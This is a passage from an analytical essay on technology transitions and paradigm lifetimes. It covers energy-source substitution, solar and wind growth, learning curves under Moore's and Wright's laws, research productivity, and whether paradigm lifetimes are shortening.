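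Much of the dispute is about definitions, including the disagreements over Brazil's cars and the choice of threshold. Smil and Sovacool agree on the facts of American oil, which took about 80 years to reach a 25% share but made nearly all of that gain in the last 25 years. Two other disagreements are factual. The first is whether a late adopter's speed shows how fast the whole world can change, and Grubler and his co-authors have the better evidence on this. The second is whether deliberate policy and falling costs can make a large transition faster than any in the past, which the historical cases cannot settle.

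### Replacing the old source or adding to it

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz disputes that past energy transitions happened. In *More and More and More* (2024), he argues that the world added new energy sources to the old ones and that the sources depended on one another. Coal mines, for instance, needed timber to support their roofs, and by the early twentieth century British mines used about as much wood as the country had burned for fuel in the mid-eighteenth century. World coal use reached a record of about 8.8 billion tonnes in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Sovacool had likewise concluded that most transitions were cumulative.

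A rising share for the successor and rising use of the incumbent are compatible as long as demand grows. If the successor's share F follows a logistic curve with k = 4.39/Δt, and total demand grows at a rate g, the incumbent's output falls only once

F > g / k

Bento and Wilson cite Grübler's estimate that global changes of energy source have takeover times of 80 to 130 years. With a takeover time of 100 years and demand growing by 2% a year, the successor needs 46% of the market before use of the old source starts to fall. With a takeover time of 20 years and the same growth, it needs only 9%. When demand is growing, a slow successor therefore seems for a very long time to be only adding to the old source.

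Fressoz's argument is strongest for the whole world and weaker for single countries. Coal supplied 39% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. British coal use has fallen by about 99% since its peak in 1956. Heavy industry moving abroad explains some of this fall, but not the closure of the power stations. Energy sources also differ in how much they depend on one another. Coal mining required a steady supply of timber, while a solar panel generates as much energy as was used to make it within a year or two and then runs for decades.

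Fressoz's warning is important for carbon emissions, which depend on the absolute amount of coal burned, but the date when a paradigm loses its market depends on its share.

### Solar, wind and batteries since 2015

Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who both worked at Shell, proposed in 2009 that new energy sources follow a common path. As Grubler and his co-authors summarise it, a source grows by about 26% a year for two decades, roughly a hundredfold in all, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. Its growth then slows until its share settles.

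Ember, a think tank that compiles national electricity statistics, provides a test:

| | Output in 2015 | Output in 2024 | Yearly growth | Share of world electricity | Implied takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 256 TWh | 2,131 TWh | 27% | 1.1% to 6.9% | 21 years |
| Wind | 831 TWh | 2,494 TWh | 13% | 3.5% to 8.1% | 44 years |
| Both | 1,087 TWh | 4,625 TWh | 17% | 4.6% to 15.0% | 30 years |

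Wind fits Kramer and Haigh's rule well. Its output grew by about 23% a year in the decade before 2015, and around 2018 it reached 1% of the energy people consume, or about 5% of electricity, which makes up about a fifth of the total. In the first half of 2025 it grew by only about 8%. Solar doesn't fit, because its output grew by about 50% a year in the decade before 2015, much faster than the rule predicts, and kept growing quickly after passing the 1% mark. It had passed that mark by about 2023, yet it still grew by 29% in 2024 and by 31% in the first half of 2025.

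Sovacool reports that the energy analyst Peter Lund estimated in 2010 that wind could supply over 25% of the world's electricity, and solar 15%, no earlier than 2050. At its recent pace, solar should pass 15% before 2030, about twenty years earlier than Lund's date. Wind's share was growing by about 5% a year in early 2025, and at that rate it would reach 25% in about 2047.

Solar and wind together are on course for a takeover time of about 30 years, equal to the fastest sector transition Fouquet found in British history. They also appear to have begun displacing other sources. With k = 4.39/30 and demand growing by 2.6% a year, as it did in the first half of 2025, output from other sources should start to fall when solar and wind reach about 18% of generation. Their share in those months was 18%, and output from other sources did fall slightly. Half a year of data depends a good deal on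 the weather, so this is only an early sign.

These data don't show where solar's growth will end. If solar levels off at 50% of electricity instead of 100%, the estimated takeover time barely changes, from 21 years to 20, but the projected share in 2036 falls from 50% to 35%. Electricity is also the easier part of the energy system to change, because a solar farm feeds the same grid as a coal plant. Solar's rapid growth therefore supports Sovacool's claim that a large transition can be quick, globally as well as in small countries, but only in one sector.

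Battery storage is growing faster still, from a much smaller base. The American grid had about 1.4 gigawatts of large batteries at the end of 2020 and more than 26 at the end of 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Capacity doubled every year on average but was still about 2% of US generating capacity. Batteries have no single incumbent to replace, since they store power that other plants produce, so the time they take to replace an incumbent depends on which service one counts.

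Such examples fit the statement in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (Sovacool, Geels and colleagues, 2025) that several such transitions are now accelerating. Wind is an exception.

### Why better chip-making tools sometimes waited

Energy systems are unusually large and expensive, so evidence from another industry is useful. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten chip lithography technologies over forty years, collecting data on the tools and firms and interviewing about thirty industry experts.

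In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor says that each new technology outperformed its predecessor when it appeared, but performance explained very little about how fast chipmakers adopted it. One tool performed three or four times better than its predecessor and still failed to spread because something its users needed was missing. He compares this to an excellent camera for which nobody makes good enough film. In its official roadmaps, the industry expected new tools to become mainstream in three to five years. They usually took twice as long, and many never became mainstream.

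Adner and Kapoor argue that the speed of substitution depends on whether the new technology works with existing components and complementary products or has to wait for new ones. It also depends on whether suppliers can still improve the old technology by improving the components and products used with it.

| | Little room to improve the old technology | Much room to improve the old technology |
|---|---|---|
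| New technology works at once | Fast substitution | Gradual substitution, with both on sale |
| New technology needs missing parts | Long delay, then fast substitution | Slowest substitution |

Lithography tools that used deep ultraviolet light faced two obstacles. They needed new photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on a chip, because existing ones absorbed too much of that light. Better lenses and masks also kept the older tools competitive. Kapoor gives hybrid cars as an example of the opposite case. They used existing filling stations and gained market share much faster than electric cars, which needed chargers.

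Lithography is a problem for Benson and Magee's proposal that adoption accelerates at about the crossover. The new tool outperformed the old one from the start, but the whole system of tool, mask and resist might not overtake the old system until years later. A forecaster should therefore measure the performance of everything the customer needs to do the job.

Ten cases from one industry cannot show how general the pattern is. Hindsight may also bias the answers, because experts who know that a tool failed may find it easier to remember which parts were missing. Someone applying the two questions to a new technology would have to answer them before knowing the outcome.

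### Equipment that lasts for decades

Even when everyone prefers the successor, old equipment can slow the takeover. Suppose that every machine lasts L years, that the machines in use are evenly spread in age, and that from some date onwards all buyers choose the new kind. If total demand grows at a rate g, the old kind's share of the machines in use after t years is

(1 − t/L) × exp(−g × t)

| Life of the equipment | Time from 10% to 90%, no growth | Time from 10% to 90%, 5% growth |
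|---|---|---|
| 12.5 years, roughly a car | 10 years | 10 years |
| 40 years, roughly a power station | 32 years | 24 years |
| 80 years, roughly a building | 64 years | 33 years |

Market growth shortens the takeover most for long-lived equipment, because the successor can meet new demand without anyone scrapping a working machine. It hardly changes the takeover time for cars. These figures are minimums if owners wait for their machines to wear out, since buyers don't all switch to the successor at the same time.

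Owners can speed up replacement by scrapping old machines early. This makes sense when the full cost of a new machine, including its purchase price, is lower than the cost of running the old one. Governments can also force the change. Ontario closed its coal plants within 11 years and spent more than $21 billion on cleaner generation and $11 billion on the grid.

Railways in the United States and the Soviet Union show how the duration depends on what has to be replaced. Grubler and his co-authors give takeover times for four levels of the transport system:

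| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives (share of traffic) | 12 years | 13 years |
| Improving existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 years |
| Growth of all transport networks | 80 years | 80 years |

The track improvements were treated sleepers in the United States and electrification in the Soviet Union. If a steam locomotive lasted 30 years, replacing the whole stock only as engines wore out would have taken at least 24 years. Railways made the change in half that time, so they must have scrapped many steam engines early or moved them to lighter work. The two countries had opposite economic systems but took almost the same time, which suggests that the equipment mattered more than who made the decisions. The times were less similar for the networks, where the American railways took 17 years longer.

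Replacement times do not explain the formative phase, when there is little new equipment to buy, or a shortage of complements such as photoresists. They also differ from the time a firm takes to decide. Grubler and his co-authors cite two classic studies of industrial innovations, Edwin Mansfield's of twelve and Stephen Davies's of twenty-two. Takeover times ranged from 2 years for tin cans in American brewing to 52 years for electric hygrometers in British weaving. Adoption cost, expected profit and industry accounted for most of the variation. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much to install had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

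## Measuring lifetimes in years, in output or in research effort

Historians can give almost any paradigm a lifetime in calendar years. But people improve technologies by making more of them and learning from the experience, or by doing research, and they do far more of both in some decades than in others. A forecaster therefore has to choose how to measure a lifetime, and the main options are calendar time, cumulative production and research effort.

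### Moore's law, Wright's law and Sahal's result

In its general form, Moore's law uses calendar time as the clock. The cost of one unit falls exponentially:

c(t) = c0 × exp(−mt)

Here c0 is the cost at the start and m is the yearly rate of decline. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories, proposed that cost falls as a power of the number of units made so far:

c(x) = c1 × x^(−w)

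Here x is cumulative production, c1 is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly cost responds to production. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Wright found that aircraft became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so w was about 0.32. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing, and that cumulative production is a rough measure of how much they have learned.

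In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws can coincide. If annual production grows at a constant rate g, cumulative production soon grows at the same rate, so x = x0 × exp(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c(t) = c1 × x0^(−w) × exp(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with m = w × g. The cost of solar modules, for example, has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), and solar production was doubling roughly every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote in 2013. The past record fits a 12% fall in cost each year and a 30% fall with each doubling of production (w = 0.52) equally well.

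Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If solar production stayed at its present level, cost would still fall by 70% in ten years under Moore's law. By Wright's law, a 70% fall requires ten times the cumulative production, which would take 39 years at constant output instead of ten at the old growth rate. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in cost would also drop below 3%, the threshold for fast gains in lamps and engines, after 13 years. A run of fast gains can therefore end because production has stopped growing, even if each doubling of cumulative production still cuts cost by the same percentage.

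### Tests on peacetime records

To find out which measure forecasts better, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting on their 62 technologies. For every possible starting year and horizon, they fitted each formula to the data available by that year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
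| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | About as good |
| Moore | Time | Nearly as good, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors; dropped |

The gap between the Wright and Moore formulas was at the edge of statistical significance, and how predictable a technology was mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. The Nordhaus formula includes both time and cumulative output, so it should have been able to separate their effects. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, because when time and output both advance at a steady rate, many different combinations of the two effects fit the same data.

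Nagy and colleagues also checked Sahal's result by estimating w for each technology from its costs and production, then comparing it with m/g, the value Sahal's formula predicts. The two agreed closely across the database. The database had too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially to test whether time or cumulative production better predicts costs.

Magee and colleagues tried other measures of effort, including patents and revenue. Performance grew exponentially with time in all 28 of their domains, but in fewer than half did it fit the number of patents equally well. In some domains, performance grew exponentially even though patenting did not. This is evidence for measuring lifetimes in years, although patents are a poor measure of research because firms in some industries patent far more readily than in others. The fitted exponent relating performance to effort also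 changed with the measure of effort, while the rate of improvement over time did not depend on that choice.

Some technologies improved before anyone sold them, which challenges the output clock more directly. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 such cases, in which researchers created new materials, changed production processes and made features smaller. Wright's law can't describe this period, since its formula gives no finite cost when cumulative production is zero. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their sample doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that an output clock, which starts at the first sale, can miss a good part of a paradigm's progress.

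### American war production

Even where cost falls as cumulative production rises, production may not be the cause. A cheaper product sells more, so falling costs can raise production. Suppose that cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unconnected with production, that each 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%, and that demand would have grown by 5% a year anyway. Production then grows by 10% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production will show cost falling by 29% with every doubling of cumulative production, even though none of the fall came from experience in making the product.

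Data from the Second World War help show whether growing output lowers costs, as opposed to lower prices raising demand or costs simply falling with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, argue that American orders for weapons depended much more on the fighting than on price. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Production of many weapons then levelled off or fell, so cumulative production no longer grew in step with time. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, entered production in May 1943 and peaked at 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

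Lafond and his co-authors combined the two clocks in one formula:

c = c0 × Z^(−b) × exp(−at)

Z is experience, meaning cumulative production. The value of b gives the effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost would have fallen without it. The estimates of a and b come from three datasets. Two are monthly records, and the third gives only an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. Z includes an estimate of prewar production for unit costs and contract prices, but not for labour.

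| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Time and experience therefore each explained very roughly half of the fall. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that they contributed in similar proportions. With both in the formula, the number of units made in the current month had almost no effect, which is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause.

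The estimate of prewar experience is one source of doubt. For the unit costs of aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed that prewar production equalled 20% of wartime production, because American factories made about 300,000 planes during the war and about 60,000 before it. Changing such assumptions often attributed a larger share of the fall in costs to time, though never more than about 70% unless the assumed figures were implausible. The results for contract prices are the most fragile. When each branch could have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out the original estimate.

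The "time" effect in the first row of the table also seems to include more than ordinary technical progress. It amounts to 2.2% a month, or 26% a year, and few technologies improve that fast in peacetime. The data cover only labour, so new machinery that replaced workers could account for some of it. Lafond and colleagues also could not separate the effect of research from that of time or output, because they found no monthly research figures for individual products.

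The main limitation of the war data for studying paradigm lifetimes is that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. A paradigm usually runs through many designs over several decades, and its later gains may depend more on research than on factory practice. The data give good reason to think that output matters, but they don't justify applying a half-and-half split to a forty-year run.

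### Research effort

Foster's S-curve plots performance against research effort, and plotting it against time instead can change the curve's shape. Suppose that performance is q = L × E / (E + K), where E is cumulative research effort, L is a ceiling set by nature and K is the effort needed to reach half of it. Each additional unit of effort improves performance by less than the one before, so a plot of q against E flattens from the start and is not S-shaped. But if effort grows exponentially at rate g, then q plotted against time is exactly a logistic S-curve. The time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling then depends only on how fast developers increase effort. It is 4.39/g years, or 110 years if effort grows at 4% a year and 12.6 years if it grows at 35%.

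In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort for a range of industries, products and firms. They define research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. In their best-known case, computer chips, transistor density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.7% a year, and chipmakers had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep up the pace.

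A record of chip density by year does not show this. It is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a forecaster would extend it without asking who would pay for the next doubling.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether exponential growth is the right standard of comparison. It uses an earlier estimate from the same research, that the number of researchers rose 25-fold over 25 doublings of chip density. Chips had by then become about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. By that measure, each researcher achieved over a million times as much as one in the early 1970s. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it matters less for dating a run of fast gains, because such a run is defined by a yearly percentage.

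Nintil raises a different possibility, that the chip result depends heavily on Intel. If Intel became less efficient, research productivity would fall even if the remaining ideas were no harder to find. Researchers chasing the same improvement may also duplicate each other's work, which has a similar effect. But Nintil also cites a later study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that applied the method to Germany and China and found falling productivity there too. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* likewise reports that the research needed for further gains has risen across varied fields.

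*Draft for comment*, an essay addressed to people who worry about stagnation, points out that falling research productivity does not by itself mean that progress will slow. In chips, for example, growth in research effort offset falling productivity for more than forty years. How long a paradigm lasts in years then depends on how fast its developers can keep adding effort.

### Converting effort into years

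Suppose that a paradigm can absorb a total effort E before its fast gains end. Effort is R a year now and grows at a continuous rate g, so in year t it is R × exp(gt). Adding this up over T years gives

E = (R/g) × (exp(gT) − 1)

Solving for T gives the lifetime:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gE/R)

The ratio E/R is the number of years the paradigm would last if effort never grew. If this ratio is 20, the paradigm lasts 14.7 years when effort grows 4% a year but only 5.9 years when it grows 35%, a rate more typical of a research boom.

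| Growth of effort | Lifetime if E/R = 20 | Lifetime if E/R = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 40 years |
| 4% a year | 14.7 years | 23.9 years |
| 10% a year | 11.0 years | 16.1 years |
| 20% a year | 8.0 years | 11.0 years |
| 35% a year | 5.9 years | 7.7 years |

The second column shows how much an error in E matters. The amount of effort a paradigm can absorb isn't known in advance, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If E is twice the estimate, the paradigm lasts twice as long under constant effort, but at most 0.693/g years longer when effort is growing. That is the time effort takes to double, about two years at 35% growth. The growth rate is therefore often more important to get right than E, and it is also easier to observe.

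Fast growth also shortens the warning before a paradigm runs out. With E/R = 20 and 35% growth, the paradigm has absorbed half its total effort after 4.3 years, and only 1.6 years remain. A team that correctly estimated that it was half used up might assume another four years remained.

The formula can also estimate how long past progress would have taken if research effort had grown at a different rate. For chips, annual effort grew 18-fold in the 43 years to 2014, so the total effort over that period was (18 − 1)/0.067, or about 250 times the annual effort of 1971. If progress had depended only on total effort, the same gains would have taken about 250 years with effort held at its 1971 level, or 13 years with effort growing at 35% a year from the start.

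Thirteen years is hard to believe, because density doubled more than twenty times in that record. Chipmakers would have needed a new generation every seven months, and a chip factory takes years to build. Experiments, construction and training all take time that extra researchers can't entirely remove. Duplicated research has a milder effect. If a 10% increase in researchers gives only 7.5% more useful effort, 35% growth in researchers amounts to about 26% growth in useful effort, and the lifetime in the first example rises from 5.9 years to 7.0.

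Growth in effort may also stop, since a field expanding by 35% a year would eventually run out of money or trained people. If effort grew at that rate for three years and then stayed level, the lifetime in the example would be 8.1 years. Forecasters therefore need to estimate when growth will slow as well as how fast it is now.

### Which clock to use

Calendar time needs the least data and suits a paradigm with many designs and many contributors, especially if production and research have grown steadily and seem likely to continue doing so. Most forecasts of a few years meet these conditions, and Sahal's result means that they lose little by ignoring output and research effort. If research effort has recently accelerated, however, historical lifetimes from fields whose research grew by 4% a year will make the new paradigm look more durable than it is.

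Measuring lifetimes in output suits technologies that manufacturers improve mainly by making them, such as a single model of aircraft. It is also useful when production growth is about to change, as may soon happen with solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if their present growth continued. Growth must therefore slow before then. Using Moore's law, they forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Using Wright's law, they forecast $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios, 50% to 90% more. They consider the difference small compared with the other uncertainties, and call the choice between the two laws an open question.

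Their results for wind show that a single way of measuring lifetimes may not suit every part of a technology. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If each started as half of the total, the total would fall by 2% a year at first and by less than 1% a year after thirty years. A forecaster looking only at the total could mistake this slowdown for a sign that turbines were running out of room to improve.

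Research effort is the best measure of a paradigm's lifetime before a product goes on sale, and whenever spending changes abruptly. It can also change how we interpret a past plateau. The best duty of steam engines did not improve between 1792 and 1811, but Cornish mine owners neglected their engines for much of that time. The plateau lasted more years than the run of gains before it, but it may have been very short when measured in research effort. Gains resumed soon after the mine managers began comparing their engines in public.

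Nobody recorded how much effort went into those engines, or into most lamps, ships and early calculators, so their lifetimes can only be listed in years. To apply them to a field whose research is growing unusually fast, a forecaster has to guess how fast effort grew in each old case, convert its lifetime into E/R, and convert that back into years at the new growth rate. For example, a paradigm that lasted 20 years while effort grew 4% a year has an E/R of 31, and would last 7 years if effort grew 35% a year. This assumes that the new paradigm can absorb the same multiple of its starting effort as the old one, which is also a guess. Giving both figures is safer than choosing one.

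## Whether paradigm lifetimes are getting shorter

Research effort has grown for most of the past two centuries, so if a paradigm ends after a fixed amount of research, newer paradigms should last fewer years than older ones. Many writers on technology believe they do. But much of their evidence is about other things, such as how fast performance improves, how quickly people adopt new products, or how soon a manufacturer replaces one model with the next. All of these can speed up without paradigms getting shorter. For example, phone makers have launched new models every year for more than a decade, but every model has run on silicon transistors.

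Faster improvement shortens a run of fast gains only if the total room for improvement stays the same. A paradigm that improves at rate k until its performance has risen by a factor of G has a run of

T = ln(G) / k

years. With G = 1,000, doubling k from 10% to 20% a year cuts the run from 69 years to 35. But G varies a great deal. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes improved by 35% a year and gained about 800-fold in 19 years. Chips improved faster, by 45% a year, but they had gained 300,000-fold by 2002, so their run was already 28 years long, and it has continued since.

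### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil concluded in 2001 that "paradigm shift times are halving every decade" and that the rate of acceleration was also increasing. By his account, a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. He argued that technology speeds up its own development because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and because success attracts more money and people.

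If Kurzweil's "a few years" meant four in 2001, halving every decade gives about eight months by 2026, and a typical field would have gone through some 17 paradigms in between. The same rule gives 128 years for 1951 and about 4,100 years for 1901, so it can describe only a recent period. Kurzweil did say that the rate was current, but one of his own examples of a paradigm, the shrinking of transistors on a chip, is evidence against it. He dates the chip to about 1958, and that paradigm was still running in 2025, 67 years later.

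Kurzweil also equates the paradigm shift rate with the overall rate of technical progress. Elsewhere he has illustrated it with the time inventions took to reach mass use, starting with the telephone, which took half a century. None of these figures measures how long a paradigm lasts.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has more direct evidence, in charts of the time between milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. The milestones seem to come faster and faster. Theodore Modis, the physicist who had collected the data, objected to how Kurzweil used them. According to Modis's *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the data consisted of fourteen lists of milestones, two of which were not independent of the others. One had come without dates, so Modis supplied them himself, and the other was his own guesses. Only one list covered the whole period with its original dates. Kurzweil added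 the average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth and claimed fifteen independent sources.

Better sources might not have solved the problem, because people remember recent events in more detail. If a historian lists events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, the gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, which looks like steady acceleration. A historian who chose events the same way in 1800 would have found the same acceleration, leading up to 1800.

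Modis's criticism of the data is convincing, but his own forecasts have been inaccurate. He holds that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off, and cited Intel's forthcoming Poulson chip as evidence of the slowdown. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many, though that count includes its graphics processor.

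### Evidence that technologies improve faster

The evidence that improvement is speeding up is better than the evidence that paradigm lifetimes are getting shorter, at least in information technology. But the shrinking doubling times in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* come from series that track the best device of any kind, so they describe the envelope across paradigms. If three successive paradigms each led for 20 years and improved by 10%, 20% and 30% a year respectively, the envelope's doubling time would fall from 6.9 years to 2.3, even though each paradigm led for the same length of time.

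The acceleration may also have stopped. The price-performance of AI hardware now improves by about 36% a year, compared with the 61% Nordhaus found for computers around 2000. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, reports that computing power per thousand dollars in 2023 was about a hundredth of what Kurzweil had projected, even by his own data.

Sood and colleagues looked for acceleration in a wider range of technologies. In their step-and-wait model, technologies introduced more recently tended to improve in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. Once the year was accounted for, however, later entrants to the same market tended to take smaller steps. The researchers also report a correlation above 0.6 between growth rate and calendar year.

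Lighting accounts for much of this pattern. The median wait between steps was 5.7 years for the seven technologies introduced before 1950 and 4.5 years for the eighteen introduced since. Without the lamps, the older technologies had the shorter median wait, at 3.1 years against 4.5, though only four of them remain. The introduction years, steps and waits in the published table give a correlation of only about 0.4 between introduction year and the logarithm of the growth rate, so the figure of 0.6 presumably uses other dates. Leaving out lighting lowers the 0.4 to about 0.25, which could easily be chance in a sample of twenty. Sood and colleagues give a t-value of 247 for the effect of introduction year on waits, which must greatly overstate its certainty. Each technology has only one introduction year, so the evidence amounts to 25 cases.

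The gaps between introductions of successive technologies also did not shrink in every market. They stayed between 24 and 33 years in lighting and grew from 58 years to 142 in car batteries. The other four markets (storage, monitors, printers and data transfer) do suggest shrinking, with first gaps of 45, 38, 22 and 15 years and no later gap longer than 20. But the record ends in 2009, so the longest gap it could show after a technology introduced in 1990 is 19 years.

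### Adoption lags and product lives

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The average lag was 45 years, and countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. The trend is plausible, since mobile phones reached poor countries much faster than railways did. Its size is less certain because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 could not have a lag of more than 30 years in these data, and countries that had not yet adopted it would be missing from the average.

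Takeover within a single country may have sped up as well. *New product diffusion acceleration* (2000) found earlier evidence for this scant and examined 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. Going from 10% to 90% of its eventual maximum took an estimated 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. These figures depend on the estimated maximum, which is hard to know while a product is still spreading. If the estimate is too low, the product seems closer to saturation than it is, and its adoption looks faster than it is.

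Faster adoption shortens the period in which an old paradigm loses its market. It does not bring forward the invention of a successor.

Barry Bayus, a marketing researcher, tested the belief that product lives are shrinking by studying desktop computers, where one would most expect it to be true. INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998) reports that he found no shortening in the lives of either individual models or the technologies inside them. He also found that manufacturers had not systematically cut the lives of products within their own lines. He thought the confusion came partly from observers defining a product differently.

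Buyers may have thought model lives were getting shorter because more models were on sale. If every model sells for three years, a market with 30 models needs 10 new ones a year, and a market with 300 needs 100. Bayus's finding is fairly strong evidence about personal computers up to the 1990s, but it covers only one industry. It is also weak evidence about paradigms, since computer makers could have replaced their models every month without abandoning the chip.

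### Technological revolutions half a century apart

On a larger scale, Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions since the 1770s. Economists call such cycles, which last roughly half a century, long waves or Kondratiev waves, after the Russian economist who described them in the 1920s. Perez dates each revolution from an event that showed investors what the new technology could do.

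| Revolution | Opening event | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | 58 |
| Steam and railways | The *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | 46 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steelworks, 1875 | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 63 |
| Information technology | Intel's first microprocessor, 1971 | 55+ |

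The four completed gaps between the starts of Perez's technological revolutions average 50 years and are not getting shorter. Perez explains this cycle mainly by financial and social forces. Investors crowd into a new technology until a bubble bursts, governments and firms then build the institutions needed to spread it widely, and investors move on once its markets are saturated. If people and institutions set the pace, better research tools would not necessarily speed up the cycle.

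Four gaps are very little evidence, though. A straight line fitted to them shows the gaps lengthening by 0.2 years per revolution, but the 95% range runs from shortening by about 31 years to lengthening by about 32, so they could be shrinking or growing rapidly. The dates are also a matter of judgement. If the fourth revolution began in 1886, when Benz patented his petrol car, the last two completed gaps would be 11 and 85 years. If deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 started a sixth revolution, the gap after 1971 was 41 years.

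Each revolution also contains many paradigms, so a steady rhythm of revolutions would be compatible with shrinking paradigm lifetimes.

### How counting finished cases creates a trend

Suppose that paradigm lifetimes have not changed, and that a paradigm is equally likely to last 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 years, an average of 40. Seven paradigms, one with each lifetime, begin in each of the years below, and a researcher collects the data in 2026.

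| Year of introduction | Finished by 2026 | Average lifetime of finished paradigms | Average if unfinished ones count at their present age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 7 of 7 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 1966 | 6 of 7 | 35 years | 39 years |
| 1986 | 4 of 7 | 25 years | 31 years |
| 2006 | 2 of 7 | 15 years | 19 years |
| 2016 | 1 of 7 | 10 years | 10 years |

A researcher who counted only finished paradigms would conclude that lifetimes had fallen from 40 years to 10, halving every 35 years. This decline comes entirely from the survey date, because a paradigm introduced in 2016 can have finished by 2026 only if it lasted ten years or less. Counting unfinished paradigms at their current age makes the decline gentler at first, but still gives a false lifetime of 10 years for those introduced in 2016.

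If every paradigm lasted exactly 40 years, dropping the unfinished ones would remove all those that began after 1986 but leave the average unchanged. Counting them at their present age would make a paradigm from 2006 appear to last half as long as one from 1986.

A simple way to avoid the error is to compare how many paradigms in each group end within the same number of years. In this example, two of the seven paradigms in every group, including the 2006 group, end within 20 years. Researchers cannot include the 2016 group in this comparison until 2036.

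### The trend in lighting, engines, computing and transport

The four case tables contain 25 paradigms with a usable introduction date. Five of them still had no successor in 2026: the LED, the combined-cycle plant, the chip, the motor ship and the electric car. The table below gives the median introduction gap for the paradigms of each period. A median can still be calculated when some gaps are unfinished, as long as those gaps are already longer than the median.

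| Paradigm introduced | Gaps (unfinished) | Median, finished gaps only | Median, all gaps | Median, lasting successors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1850 | 8 (0) | 64 years | 64 years | 64 years |
| 1850–1920 | 9 (2) | 33 years | 49 years | 56 years |
| After 1920 | 8 (3) | 14 years | 26 years | 61 years or more |

The median gap falls by more than three-quarters if only finished gaps are counted, but by 60% if unfinished ones are included. The 60% fall is equivalent to halving about every 110 years, far slower than the halving every decade that Kurzweil proposed.

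The last column uses a revised list. It counts the electric car's return in 2010 as the petrol car's successor, because the first electric cars disappeared. It leaves out Concorde, which airlines retired without replacing, and relay computers, which never had the lowest cost. It also leaves out the gap after the electric car, which returned only 16 years ago. With these changes, the median barely moves between the first two periods and does not fall after 1920. The share of paradigms with a successor within 40 years still rises, from one in eight before 1850 to three in seven after 1920. So the lifetimes of recent paradigms may vary more than those of old ones, with some replaced quickly and others lasting more than 60 years.

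Most of the short gaps are in computing. Relays, tubes and separate transistors account for three of the five finished gaps after 1920, and all three began between 1939 and 1956. Excluding computing and counting every successor gives medians of 64, 46 and at least 44 years. The acceleration may have been a single burst in computing that ended when the chip arrived.

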